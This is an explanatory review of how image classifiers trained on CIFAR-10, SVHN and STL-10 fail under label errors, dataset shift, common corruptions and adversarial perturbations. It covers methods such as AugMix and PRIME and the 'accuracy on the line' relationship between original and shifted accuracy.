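Some SVHN failures may be due to wrong labels, but the evidence for this is mostly anecdotal. *Multi-Class Multi-Instance Count Conditioned Adversarial Image Generation* (2021), a paper on generating images, mentions that incorrect labels were common in the original SVHN dataset but gives no count. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) audited ten other test sets and found that 0.54% of the labels in CIFAR-10 and 0.15% of those in MNIST, a benchmark of handwritten digits, were wrong.

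Cropping the digits also makes some labels ambiguous. Netzer and colleagues widened each digit's box to a square. According to Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for Street View House Numbers*, this brings neighbouring digits into the image, though the label refers to only one digit. *Unsupervised Disentanglement of Content and Style via Variance-Invariance Constraints* (2024) reports that the boxes are not always tight or complete and that the digit is not always centred.

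Label errors can explain a larger share of an accurate network's failures. If SVHN had the same share of wrong labels as CIFAR-10, label errors could account for a third of the failures of the best Wide-ResNet from 2016, which had a 1.64% error rate, but only about a twentieth of model A's failures on the pool. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) measured this effect on ImageNet, where two teams have relabelled the validation images. About 11% of labels were wrong overall, but the share was 61% among images that all 66 classifiers in one group got wrong. An SVHN audit could start with the digits that every good network misclassifies.

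### SVHN classifiers on handwritten digits

All of SVHN's images come from Street View, so even a carefully chosen held-out set gives little information about failures on digits from elsewhere. Several studies have tested SVHN-trained networks on the handwritten digits of MNIST and USPS. *Tent* (2020), a paper on adapting networks to new data, used a 26-layer ResNet. *An In-Depth Analysis of Adversarial Discriminative Domain Adaptation for Digit Classification* (Choi, Rodriguez and Young, 2024) used a variant of LeNet, an early convolutional network, and converted the SVHN images to greyscale. The most recent results, in *Trust-Aware Joint Feature-Prediction Discrepancy for Robust Domain Adaptation* (2026), are for a small convolutional network and a small vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches.

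| Network trained on SVHN | Failure rate on SVHN | Failure rate on MNIST | Failure rate on USPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-26 (*Tent*) | – | 18.2% | 19.3% |
| LeNet variant (Choi and colleagues) | 13.1% | 42.9% | 40.3% |
| Small convolutional network (*Trust-Aware Joint Feature-Prediction Discrepancy for Robust Domain Adaptation*) | 5.5% | 31.4% | 24.6% |
| Small vision transformer (same study) | 6.2% | 29.7% | 23.5% |

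An SVHN-trained network fails on MNIST digits because they look unfamiliar, with white pen strokes on a black background. The digits are not hard in themselves, since the same small convolutional network reaches 99.6% accuracy on MNIST when it trains on MNIST. *Tent* cut the ResNet's MNIST failure rate from 18.2% to 8.2% by using unlabelled MNIST images to adjust only its normalization layers, which rescale the signals inside the network. Much of the loss therefore came from differences that a simple rescaling could correct. In the opposite direction, a network trained on MNIST failed on 71.3% of SVHN images, and the same adjustment raised that rate.

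The SVHN failure rate may not even be a good way to choose between models. *Towards Accurate Model Selection in Deep Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2026) found that the version of a network with the lowest failure rate on SVHN did poorly on MNIST.

### How much STL-10 scores depend on training

STL-10 has only 5,000 labelled training images, so its scores depend heavily on how a network uses them. Li and colleagues trained their models on those images or a subset of them, and scores on the same held-out set ranged from 53.6% for a ResNet-34 to 71.8% for a ShuffleNet.

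The number of labels has a large effect. *Deep Linear Discriminant Analysis* (2015) trained the same kind of network on 1,000 and on 4,000 images, with a loss function that pushes the classes apart. The training procedure matters about as much. In *Training Neural Networks with Local Error Signals* (2019), a plain convolutional network scored 66.9% with ordinary training and 79.5% when each layer learned from its own error signal. The paper also lists results for a Wide-ResNet with and without cutout. *Stochastic Optimization of Plain Convolutional Neural Networks with Simple methods* (2020) scored higher without skip connections by combining several known training techniques.

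| Network | Labelled STL-10 images | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34, model A (Li and colleagues) | up to 5,000 | 54.8% |
| ShuffleNet, model A (Li and colleagues) | up to 5,000 | 71.8% |
| Convolutional network (*Deep Linear Discriminant Analysis*) | 1,000 | 67.0% |
| Same network | 4,000 | 81.5% |
| WRN-16-8 (*Training Neural Networks with Local Error Signals*) | 5,000 | 76.5% |
| WRN-16-8 with cutout (same study) | 5,000 | 79.2% |
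| Plain convolutional network (*Stochastic Optimization of Plain Convolutional Neural Networks with Simple methods*) | 5,000 | 88.1% |

By comparison, the choice of 1,000 labelled training images matters little, at least for networks first trained on the unlabelled images. The official protocol averages results over ten fixed training sets of 1,000 images. *Self-Supervised Feature Learning by Learning to Spot Artifacts* (2018) lists published scores of 70% to 78% under this protocol, with standard deviations of only 0.3 to 0.8 points. But *Barely-Supervised Learning* (2021) reports that the choice can make a large difference when there are only a few labels per class.

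Pretraining on other images also helps. *Knowledge Flow* (2019) reports that starting from a network trained on CIFAR-10 or on CIFAR-100, its 100-class counterpart, reduced STL-10 errors by more than 10%. *Wiggling Weights to Improve the Robustness of Classifiers* (Gulshad, Sosnovik and Smeulders, 2021) reports 84.4% accuracy for a ResNet-152 pretrained on ImageNet, and 95.5% for a modified version that applies transformed copies of each filter. The 84.4% is probably a low estimate of what pretraining can do, since the plain convolutional network did better without pretraining. However, the overlap between STL-10 and ImageNet may have inflated both scores.

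## What happens to these classifiers under noise, blur and other damage to the image?

An ordinary ResNet-18 misclassifies 5% of CIFAR-10's test images. On copies of the same images with noise, blur, simulated bad weather or compression damage, it misclassifies 26% on average, according to *PRIME* (2021), a paper on a training method of that name. The failure rate varies widely with the kind of damage, and is 6% after a change in brightness and 55% under the most harmful type of noise.

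### How CIFAR-10-C works

These figures come from CIFAR-10-C, the usual benchmark for such tests. In *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) presented programs that imitate 15 kinds of corruption, each at five levels of severity. They applied the programs mainly to ImageNet but also released CIFAR-10-C, which contains 75 damaged copies of the 10,000-image test set. They ask researchers not to train on the 15 corruptions, because the benchmark is meant to measure how well a classifier handles kinds of damage that were not in its training data.

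Unlike newly collected sets such as CIFAR-10.1, CIFAR-10-C consists of damaged copies of the original test images, so a loss of accuracy must come from the damage and not from a different choice of images. But severe damage may make a 32-by-32-pixel image unrecognizable even to people, and then the original label is no longer a fair standard.

If E(c, s) is a classifier's failure rate for corruption c at severity s, its average error on CIFAR-10-C is

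average error = (1/75) × the sum of E(c, s) over all 15 corruptions and 5 severities

For ImageNet, Hendrycks and Dietterich divide a classifier's total error on each corruption by that of AlexNet, a network from 2012, so that hard and easy corruptions count about equally. *AugMix* (Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues, 2019) and *PRIME* do not do this on CIFAR-10-C, so the corruptions that cause the most failures count most in their averages.

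A second measure subtracts the error on undamaged images, leaving only the errors that the damage adds. By that measure, Hendrycks and Dietterich found almost no progress on ImageNet between AlexNet and the ResNets. The newer networks did better on damaged images mainly because they were more accurate overall.

File format can also affect accuracy. ImageNet-C comes as JPEG files, and the compression adds damage of its own. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) tested an ImageNet network on images with severe Gaussian noise. Its accuracy was 57% when the noise was added directly and 10% on the downloadable files, although people can hardly see the difference. The CIFAR-10-C files are uncompressed, so they avoid this problem.

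### Failure rates by type and severity

The table gives *PRIME*'s results for an ordinary ResNet-18, averaged over the five severities. Its failure rate on the original test images was 5.0%.

| Group | Corruption | What it imitates | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian noise | low light | 54.9% |
| Noise | Shot noise | random variation in the light reaching the sensor | 41.3% |
| Noise | Impulse noise | bit errors, which appear as stray coloured pixels | 45.1% |
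| Blur | Defocus blur | a picture out of focus | 16.8% |
| Blur | Glass blur | a view through frosted glass | 46.7% |
| Blur | Motion blur | a camera moving quickly | 23.1% |
| Blur | Zoom blur | a camera moving towards the object | 20.9% |
| Weather | Snow | falling snow | 16.9% |
| Weather | Frost | ice crystals on the lens | 20.7% |
| Weather | Fog | fog | 11.0% |
| Weather | Brightness | stronger daylight | 6.4% |
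| Digital | Contrast | poor lighting | 23.7% |
| Digital | Elastic | stretching of small regions | 16.1% |
| Digital | Pixelation | enlargement of a low-resolution image | 24.9% |
| Digital | JPEG | compression | 22.1% |
| | **Average** | | **26.0%** |

Four of the 15 corruptions, the three kinds of noise and glass blur, account for almost half of all failures. The average therefore depends on how many kinds of noise the benchmark includes. Counting the three kinds as one would lower the average from 26.0% to 22.8%. *Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks* (2021) makes this point more generally. Two corruptions overlap if networks that do well on one also tend to do well on the other, and a benchmark with many overlapping corruptions gives a lopsided estimate.

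The ResNet-18's failure rate also rose with the severity of the damage, which the average doesn't show. It failed on 12.6% of the images at the mildest level, two and a half times its original rate, and on 43.3% at the highest. The mildest damage raised its failure rate by about the same factor as the new images of CIFAR-10.1 raised WRN-28-10's.

Some corruptions do little harm until they are severe. In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, an ordinary WRN-28-10 misclassified 5.1%, 5.3%, 6.0%, 8.3% and 23.4% of images as fog thickened from level 1 to level 5. Nearly half of the errors came from the thickest fog, so the average of 9.6% is higher than the error rate at any of the other four levels.

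Results from different studies don't always match. The WRN-28-10 misclassified 7.8% of the images with altered contrast, while the ResNet-18 in the table misclassified 23.7%. It's unclear how much of that gap comes from the networks and how much from how each team trained or tested them, so comparisons are safest within one study.

### AugMix: training on mixtures of altered images

The obvious remedy is to train on damaged images, but a network may then learn to handle only the kinds of damage it has seen. AugMix, the method of Hendrycks and colleagues, instead trains on a wide variety of mild alterations, none of which is among the 15 corruptions. It processes each training image x as follows:

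1. It builds three chains of one to three random operations, such as a small rotation, a shift or a reduction in the number of colour levels. The list leaves out blur, noise and changes of brightness or contrast.
2. It applies each chain to a copy of x and averages the three results with random weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ that add up to 1.
3. It blends this average with the original image, using another random weight m between 0 and 1:

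x_mixed = m·x + (1 − m)·(w₁·chain₁(x) + w₂·chain₂(x) + w₃·chain₃(x))

Long chains of operations can make a picture unrecognisable. Averaging the results of several short chains and mixing in some of the original picture gives variety while staying closer to it.

AugMix also changes the loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce. For each image it makes two mixed versions and obtains three sets of class probabilities: p₀ for the original, and p₁ and p₂ for the mixtures. The loss is

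L(p₀, y) + λ·JS(p₀, p₁, p₂)

where L is the usual penalty for giving the correct label y a low probability and λ sets the weight of the second term. JS is the Jensen-Shannon divergence. To compute it, one averages the three sets of probabilities to get M, measures how far each set lies from M with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, and averages the three distances. It is zero when all three sets agree, so the network learns to give the same answer for an image and its altered versions.

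Hendrycks and colleagues tested the parts separately on a WRN-40-2.

| Training of WRN-40-2 | Average error on CIFAR-10-C |
|---|---|
| Ordinary (random flips and crops) | 26.9% |
| One random chain of operations per image | 17.0% |
| One random chain, with the JS term | 14.7% |
| Mixed chains, without the JS term | 13.1% |
| AugMix (mixed chains and the JS term) | 11.2% |

Variety alone accounted for almost two thirds of the improvement. Error on the original test images was 4.9% with AugMix, compared with 5.2% with ordinary training. AugMix also made predictions steadier. On sequences of images in which the damage changes slightly from one frame to the next, the network changed its answer between neighbouring frames 1.6% of the time, compared with 4.2% after ordinary training.

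Classifiers with nearly the same accuracy on the original images can differ widely on damaged ones. In *PRIME*'s tests, a ResNet-18 trained with AugMix was 0.2 percentage points more accurate on the original images than one with ordinary training, but it misclassified 20.7% of the images with Gaussian noise, compared with 54.9% for the other.

### Do the gains carry over to other kinds of damage?

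*Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* trained a WRN-28-10 on images with added Gaussian noise (standard deviation 0.1) and compared it with one trained normally.

| Corruption | Failure rate, ordinary training | Failure rate, training with noise |
|---|---|---|
| Shot noise | 40.7% | 8.2% |
| Glass blur | 48.9% | 20.4% |
| JPEG | 22.8% | 10.0% |
| Motion blur | 18.8% | 28.4% |
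| Fog | 9.6% | 28.5% |
| Contrast | 7.8% | 41.1% |
| Average of 15 corruptions | 23.7% | 18.8% |

The noise-trained network did almost five points better on average than the ordinary network, but it did worse on eight of the 15 corruptions. The 15 here include speckle noise and Gaussian blur in place of Gaussian noise and frost. At the most severe contrast level, the noise-trained network's failure rate was 80.6%, compared with 14.3% for the ordinary network. Choosing between the two by their averages alone would therefore favour the one that fails on most very flat, grey images.

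*A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (2019) explains the pattern through spatial frequencies. Any image is a sum of wave patterns, in which low frequencies carry gradual changes in light and colour and high frequencies carry fine detail. An ordinary CIFAR-10 network is very sensitive to changes in all but the lowest frequencies. Training with noise makes it much less sensitive to changes in the high frequencies but more sensitive to changes in the lowest ones, where fog and contrast mostly act.

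Researchers can aim training at a particular weakness. In *Fourier-Based Augmentations for Improved Robustness and Uncertainty Calibration*, Soklaski, Yee and Tsiligkaridis (2022) added wave patterns to the image alterations that AugMix uses. Their method beat AugMix on CIFAR-10-C overall and cut the error on some severe noise and digital corruptions by more than ten percentage points.

AugMix succeeds partly because some of its alterations resemble the benchmark's corruptions. Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, point out that overlaying shifted copies of a picture looks much like motion blur. Solarizing, another AugMix operation, inserts bright pixels much as impulse noise does. Training can therefore include alterations similar to the 15 corruptions even when the corruptions themselves are left out.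 *PRIME*'s results fit this account. AugMix cut a ResNet-18's failures by about two thirds on motion blur and impulse noise, but by only 43% on JPEG compression and 26% on fog.

To test the idea, Mintun and colleagues trained WRN-40-2 networks with all 512 combinations of nine simple image operations. They described each training alteration and each corruption by how much it shifted the internal features of a trained network, then measured the distance from each corruption to the nearest sampled alteration. Error tended to be lower when this distance was smaller, with a rank correlation above 0.6 for 12 of the 15 corruptions. Brightness was an exception.

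They also trained networks on a mixture of images with impulse noise and images with motion blur. The error on impulse noise stayed low until the share of noisy images was close to zero. A few relevant examples seem to be enough to keep the error low, which helps explain why training on varied images works.

Mintun and colleagues then built a second set of corruptions, chosen to be unlike the first, and found that the gains from methods designed for robustness were considerably smaller on it. *PRIME* reports results for ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet and on ImageNet-R, a set of paintings, embroidery and other artistic versions of ImageNet's objects.

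| Training method | Gain on the usual corruptions | Gain on the dissimilar corruptions | Gain on ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|---|
| AugMix | 9.1 points | 6.5 points | 4.8 points |
| PRIME | 15.8 points | 9.6 points | 6.0 points |

Both methods still help on images they were not designed for, but PRIME's lead over AugMix falls from 6.7 points to 1.2. *PRIME* also cites earlier work in which improvements on artificial blur carried over to real blurred photographs.

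A method that improves accuracy on new natural images may not improve it on corrupted ones. Cutout helped WRN-28-10 on CIFAR-10.1, but when Hendrycks and colleagues tested WRN-40-2 on CIFAR-10-C, its error was 26.8% with Cutout and 26.9% without it.

### Mild and severe damage

The best training method can depend on how bad the damage is. PRIME trains on images altered by random filters, warps and colour changes. The table compares PRIME, AugMix and ordinary training on ResNet-18, using figures from the *PRIME* paper.

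| Severity | Ordinary training | AugMix | PRIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original images | 5.0% | 4.8% | 5.8% |
| 1 | 12.6% | 6.9% | 7.2% |
| 2 | 18.3% | 8.2% | 8.4% |
| 3 | 24.3% | 10.1% | 9.6% |
| 4 | 31.7% | 13.3% | 11.4% |
| 5 | 43.3% | 18.3% | 14.4% |

AugMix has a lower failure rate than PRIME up to level 2 and a higher one from level 3. PRIME has the lower average failure rate, 10.2% against 11.4%, but a user whose images are mostly clean or slightly damaged would do better with AugMix.

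Li, Hong and colleagues (2023), in *Robustness May Be More Brittle Than We Think*, studied this problem with more than 20 training methods. Their clearest results are for MNIST digits with increasing noise. They trained networks on clean and very slightly noisy digits, then picked those that did best at a moderate noise level. At that level, ordinary ResNet-50 networks scored 97.4% and those trained with a method called spectral decoupling scored 97.8%. Two noise levels higher, the ordinary networks scored 54.8% and the others 76.5%, so a test at the moderate level would not have shown the gap of more than 20 points.

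A similar pattern appeared on a low-light version of CIFAR-10, made by darkening the images and adding shot noise. The models that did best under mild shifts were often much worse than others under stronger ones. Larger networks narrowed the gap but did not close it. Training on strongly damaged images protected networks against all milder damage in some tasks, but in others it helped little or even reduced accuracy on milder damage. CLIP models, which are pretrained on huge collections of images, could lose far more accuracy after being adapted to a new task than networks trained from scratch, even under a very mild shift, when that kind of shift was rare in their pretraining data.

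Severity levels are also hard to compare between corruptions, because Hendrycks and Dietterich set them by how the images look. Gulshad and colleagues, who damaged both CIFAR-10 and STL-10 images, adjusted the strength of each perturbation until it lowered an ordinary ResNet-152's accuracy by about ten points. On CIFAR-10, this took a mean squared difference between the original and altered pixels of 12 for Gaussian noise, 18 for blur, 200 for covering part of the object and 603 for a wave-like distortion.

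The network with transformed filters was trained on clean images, but it classified damaged images from both datasets better than the original network did, even when its filters did not model the kind of damage. Part of the improvement on STL-10 may come from the modified network's much higher accuracy on clean STL-10 images. The comparison used only the level of damage that caused a ten-point loss in accuracy, so it doesn't show how either network behaves as damage grows from mild to severe. Many SVHN digits are already blurred, so error rates on the ordinary SVHN images also include some of the effect of damage.

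### Deliberate attacks

An adversarial perturbation is a small change calculated to make a classifier fail on a particular image. *Robustness and invariance properties of image classifiers* (Modas, 2022) defines it as the change, within a set size limit, that maximises the classifier's loss on that image. CIFAR-10-C measures average performance over damage that doesn't depend on the classifier, whereas accuracy under attack measures the worst case. *RobustBench* (2020), a public leaderboard for accuracy under attack, mainly uses a CIFAR-10 limit of 8/255, which lets an attack change each colour value of a pixel by at most 8 steps on a scale from 0 to 255. An ordinary WRN-28-10 classifies about 96% of the original images correctly, but almost none after such an attack. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared the leaderboard's 98 defended models with undefended ones. The defended models averaged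 87.5% accuracy on the original images and 53.4% under attack. The most robust, a Wide-ResNet with 94 layers, scored 93.6% and 75.3%.

Most of these models get their robustness from adversarial training, or training on images altered to fool the model. This training does not reliably protect against ordinary damage. In tests by Hendrycks and colleagues, it lowered WRN-40-2's error on CIFAR-10-C only from 26.9% to 26.2% and raised its error on the original images from 5.2% to 17.1%. *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* reports that it cut accuracy on the most severe contrast corruption from 85.7% to 55.3%.

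Sournac, Ben Jmaa and Braeckeveldt (2026), in *Robustness Meets Uncertainty*, compared recent forms of adversarial training on original, attacked and corrupted images, using a WRN-34-10 for CIFAR-10. They combined each form with four kinds of data augmentation, including Cutout and AugMix, so that the result would not depend on one favourable choice. Several methods made the network more accurate under attack but worse at ranking its predictions by uncertainty. A system that rejects uncertain predictions would then accept more wrong ones.

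## Can accuracy on images from another source, such as STL-10, be predicted from the original score?

Yes, if the network was trained only on CIFAR-10 and someone has already tested other networks on the new images. Networks that score higher on CIFAR-10 also score higher on STL-10, and on a suitable scale the relationship is close enough to a straight line to predict one score from the other. Each new set of images needs its own line, and fitting it requires labels for those images. The line can also be badly wrong for some kinds of noise and for models trained on other data.

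### One line for hundreds of models

The main evidence comes from *Accuracy on the Line*, in which John Miller, Ludwig Schmidt and seven colleagues trained about 3,000 models, 1,895 of them on CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 models included ResNets with 18 to 101 layers, many other convolutional networks, and older methods that work directly on the pixels, such as random forests and nearest neighbours. For each shifted set, the team plotted the models' accuracy on that set against their original accuracy and fitted a straight line.

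| Shifted set | What changes | Models | R² of the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 | new images, same source | 1,060 | 0.995 |
| CIFAR-10.2 | new images, same source | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| STL-10 | images from ImageNet | 456 | 0.995 |
| CINIC-10 | images from ImageNet | 949 | 0.991 |
| CIFAR-10-C, fog | artificial fog on the original images | 790 | 0.990 |
| CIFAR-10-C, brightness | brighter versions of the original images | 519 | 0.940 |

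R² is the share of the variation in shifted accuracy that the line accounts for, so a value of 1 would mean every model lies exactly on the line. CINIC-10 is a larger benchmark with CIFAR-10's ten classes that combines CIFAR-10 images with shrunken ImageNet pictures. Miller's team used only the ImageNet pictures, which gave them 70,000 test images.

The older methods fell on the same lines as the networks. For CIFAR-10.2, CINIC-10 and fog, the team also varied the models' settings, tested ResNets after each of 350 passes through the training data, and trained models on subsets of 1,000 to 40,000 images. These changes moved the models along the lines but not off them. A half-trained ResNet therefore loses about as much accuracy on the new images as a fully trained model with the same original score.

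The R² of 0.995 depends partly on how widely the models' accuracies are spread. Suppose the shifted accuracies have a standard deviation of 0.5 on the scale the team used. The typical distance from the line is then √0.005 × 0.5 = 0.035, or about 0.6 percentage points for a model with 90% accuracy. If the test included only good networks, with a standard deviation of 0.15, the same scatter would give an R² of 0.94. Miller and colleagues conjecture that the line for CIFAR-10.1 is accurate to within one percentage point for models with ordinary training on CIFAR-10. They say their results support this hypothesis but do not prove it.

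### Matching the classes of CIFAR-10 and STL-10

CIFAR-10 and STL-10 share nine classes. The tenth is frog in CIFAR-10 and monkey in STL-10. The team removed the monkeys from STL-10's 13,000 labelled images, which left 11,700, and removed the frogs from CIFAR-10's test set. They also stopped the models from answering "frog", so a model that gives a picture a probability of 0.5 for frog and 0.4 for deer answers "deer".

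The original score used for the STL-10 line is therefore a nine-class score, which can differ slightly from a model's usual CIFAR-10 accuracy. The line also leaves out monkeys, which make up a tenth of STL-10's labelled images and which a CIFAR-10 network always gets wrong, so a network that scores 80% on the shared classes scores at most 72% across all ten STL-10 classes.

### The probit scale and a worked example

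Accuracy cannot exceed 100%, so a straight line on an ordinary scale has to break down somewhere. Recht and colleagues' line for CIFAR-10.1, for example, gave even a perfect model a failure rate of 3.7%. The probit scale avoids this problem by replacing an accuracy p with Φ⁻¹(p). Here Φ(z) is the probability that a normally distributed variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 falls below z. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1, 97.7% becomes about 2, and 100% is infinitely far away. The line is

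Φ⁻¹(shifted accuracy) = a × Φ⁻¹(original accuracy) + b

Two of the networks that Recht and colleagues tested on CIFAR-10.1 are enough to draw such a line.

| Network | Original accuracy | On the probit scale | New accuracy | On the probit scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-110 | 93.5% | 1.5141 | 85.2% | 1.0451 |
| WRN-28-10 | 95.9% | 1.7392 | 89.7% | 1.2646 |

On the probit scale, the line through the two networks has slope a = (1.2646 − 1.0451) / (1.7392 − 1.5141) = 0.975 and intercept b = 1.2646 − 0.975 × 1.7392 = −0.431. The best network in that study, a PyramidNet, scored 98.4% on the original test set, or 2.1444 on the probit scale. The line predicts 0.975 × 2.1444 − 0.431 = 1.660, and Φ(1.660) is about 95.2%. The network actually scored 95.5%. A line through the same two networks' untransformed accuracies has a slope of 4.5 / 2.4 = 1.875 and predicts 89.7 + 1.875 × 2.5 = 94.4%.

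This example illustrates the method but is weak evidence for the probit scale, because CIFAR-10.1 has only about 2,000 images and sampling error in the two networks' scores could move either prediction by a point or so. The fit across many models is better evidence. On CIFAR-10.2, R² was 0.98 on the ordinary scale and rounded to 1.0 on the probit scale.

A line fitted to many models can also give a different prediction. In *Agreement-on-the-Line*, Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022) used at least 150 networks to fit a slope of 0.842 and an intercept of −0.216 for the class-balanced version of CIFAR-10.1. This line gives 85.5% for ResNet-110 and 89.4% for WRN-28-10, both close to the measured scores, but 94.4% for the PyramidNet, about a point too low. Very accurate models may not follow the line as closely. Two that Miller and colleagues tested, both trained with extra unlabelled Tiny Images,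 lay above the line on CIFAR-10.1 and below it on CIFAR-10.2. Miller and colleagues could not tell whether the extra data or a poorer fit at high accuracy was the cause.

Baek and colleagues' line also shows why accuracy rises faster on the new images than on the original ones as models improve, even though the probit slope is below 1. One more point of original accuracy corresponds to about 1.1 more points on CIFAR-10.1 at an original accuracy of 80%, 1.5 at 93.5%, and about 1.8 at 95.9%. The slope of 1.69 that Recht and colleagues found on the ordinary scale is roughly an average of such values.

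### A simple model that produces a line

Miller and colleagues also built a mathematical model in which such a line has to appear. It has two equally common classes, labelled y = −1 and y = 1, and each image is a list of d numbers, x. In the original data, x is normally distributed around the point y·μ, with the same variance σ² in every direction. The shifted data have a new centre and a new spread:

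μ′ = αμ + βΔ and σ′ = γσ

The number α weakens or strengthens the difference between the classes, γ changes the noise, and Δ is a direction chosen at random, with β setting how far the centre moves along it. The classifier is linear, which means that it multiplies each number in x by a weight, adds up the results and answers with the sign of the total. If θ is the list of weights, its accuracy on the original data is

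Φ(θ·μ / (‖θ‖σ))

On the shifted data, the accuracy is

Φ((α/γ) × θ·μ / (‖θ‖σ) + (β/(γσ)) × θ·Δ / ‖θ‖)

Taking Φ⁻¹ of both accuracies turns the first into z = θ·μ / (‖θ‖σ) and the second into (α/γ)z plus a term that depends on Δ. That extra term is small because a random direction in a space with many dimensions is almost perpendicular to any direction fixed beforehand. The theorem states that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

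|Φ⁻¹(shifted accuracy) − (α/γ) × Φ⁻¹(original accuracy)| ≤ (β/(γσ)) × √(2 ln(2/δ) / d)

The models therefore lie close to a line with slope α/γ. With α = 0.7 and γ = 1, a classifier with 95% original accuracy drops to about 87.5% on the shifted data, and one with 99% drops to about 94.8%. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, so d = 3,072. With δ = 0.05 and β/(γσ) = 1, the right-hand side is 0.049, which corresponds to less than one percentage point of accuracy for a classifier that scores 90% on the shifted data.

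The theorem explains why the two accuracies can follow a straight line, but it does not reproduce the measured lines. Its line has an intercept of zero, while the one for CIFAR-10.1 has an intercept of −0.216. The theorem also applies only to linear classifiers with two classes, although nearest neighbours and random forests followed the same line in the team's simulations.

The argument fails if Δ is not independent of the classifier. An attacker who knows the classifier can choose the worst direction for Δ, which is one reason accuracy under deliberate attack does not follow the line. Pretraining data can contain information about the shift, which can put a model above the line.

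### Noise, repeated images and other exceptions

The mathematical model also suggests why the line fails to predict accuracy under some corruptions. In real photographs, neighbouring pixels tend to have similar values, so the variation is much larger in some directions than in others. If Σ is the covariance matrix that describes this variation, a linear classifier's original accuracy is Φ(θ·μ / √(θᵀΣθ)). Multiplying Σ by a constant divides every classifier's probit score by the same number, so the models stay on a line. Adding independent noise of variance s² to each pixel changes the quantity under the root to θᵀΣθ + s²‖θ‖². The loss of accuracy then depends on the size of the weights, so two classifiers with the same original accuracy can have very different accuracies on the noisy images.

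Miller and colleagues compared models' original CIFAR-10 accuracy with their accuracy under two kinds of Gaussian noise. R² was 0.44 for ordinary noise, which changes each pixel independently, and 0.93 for noise with the same covariance as CIFAR-10's images. The original score is therefore a poor guide to accuracy under the noise in CIFAR-10-C, as the AugMix results in *PRIME* also showed.

Natural shifts can also break the linear relationship between original and new accuracy. In Camelyon17, the task is to recognise tumours in tissue images from several hospitals. Models that scored 95% on the hospitals in the training data scored anywhere from about 50% (chance) to 95% at a new hospital. Averaging over ten training runs per model did not remove this variation.

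One possible reason is that many of the tissue images come from the same few slides and look alike. To test this idea, the team used CIFAR-10's airplanes and cats to build test sets of 10,000 images, made up of a few originals and altered copies of them. The fit was poor with only one or two originals per class, and R² rose from 0.66 to 0.94 as the number of originals grew into the hundreds. Having few different training images weakened the fit much less. A set of shifted images that contains many near-copies can therefore hide a trend, or make a model look better or worse than it is.

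More training images can also stop helping when the shift is severe. Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Mixture Data for Training Cannot Ensure Out-of-distribution Generalization*, trained small Wide-ResNets (WRN-10-2) on one part of CINIC-10 and tested them on the other, then swapped the two parts. In both cases, error on the other part fell steadily as the training set grew. They then trained networks to tell birds from cats, using upright images and images rotated by 60 degrees. Extra training images lowered the error on slightly different angles, but on strongly rotated images the error did not fall steadily and stayed high. Strong blur gave a similar result.

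It is also easy to build a model that lies off the line. A program that uses WRN-28-10's answer half the time and guesses at random otherwise would score 53.0% on CIFAR-10 and 49.9% on CIFAR-10.1, while the line of Baek and colleagues predicts 43.9% on CIFAR-10.1 for a model with that original score. Nobody would use such a program, but it shows that the line describes the models people usually train, not every possible classifier.

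### Pretrained models

Miller and colleagues found that networks pretrained on ImageNet and then trained further on CIFAR-10 were more accurate on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-10.2 than networks trained from scratch, but both groups fell on the same line relating accuracy on the two datasets.

ImageNet networks that had never trained on CIFAR-10 lay above the line. They lost some accuracy on CIFAR-10.2, but less than their original scores implied. The team gave them CIFAR-10 images without further training and translated their answers, for example by counting more than 100 dog breeds as "dog". According to the team, training on CIFAR-10 favours patterns that work better on its own test set, and the new images are also somewhat harder. CLIP also lay slightly above the line, both without further training and with a retrained last layer.

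The 2026 results of Zhou and colleagues can be used to check the line on newer models. The table compares these models' scores on the balanced version of CIFAR-10.1 with the scores that Baek and colleagues' line predicts from the same original scores.

| Model | Original accuracy | Line's prediction for CIFAR-10.1 | Measured accuracy | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-2B, no CIFAR-10 labels | 96.0% | 89.6% | 93.2% | +3.6 |
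| Qwen3.5-4B, no CIFAR-10 labels | 96.9% | 91.2% | 94.3% | +3.1 |
| Qwen3.5-2B, adapted with 64 images per class | 97.0% | 91.4% | 95.1% | +3.7 |
| CLIP, no CIFAR-10 labels | 90.1% | 80.7% | 84.5% | +3.8 |
| CLIP probe | 93.4% | 85.4% | 88.8% | +3.4 |
| DINOv2 probe | 97.6% | 92.6% | 93.8% | +1.2 |

All six models do better than the line predicts, five of them by more than three points. Only the DINOv2 probe is about as close to the line as the 2019 PyramidNet. For the adapted Qwen model, the line predicts a failure rate of 8.6%, but the actual rate is 4.9%. An old line is therefore a poor predictor of accuracy for a pretrained model that has seen few or no CIFAR-10 images.

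For STL-10 and CINIC-10, Baek and colleagues used only networks trained from scratch, because the pictures in both sets come from ImageNet.

### Newer challenges to the trend

In some settings, higher accuracy on the original images can even go with lower accuracy on shifted ones. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) made some of the labels wrong in a training set of coloured MNIST digits, then trained networks until they had memorised every label. Colour was a partly reliable clue to the label in the training images and a less reliable one in the shifted test images. With few wrong labels, networks with higher original accuracy did better on the shifted images, but with many wrong labels they did worse.

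They repeated this with satellite photographs and more than 400 networks, including ResNets with 18 to 101 layers. With wrong labels introduced at a rate of 0.5, the relationship was again negative, but only among networks that had fitted the training set perfectly. It was still positive, though weaker, among networks whose training stopped earlier.

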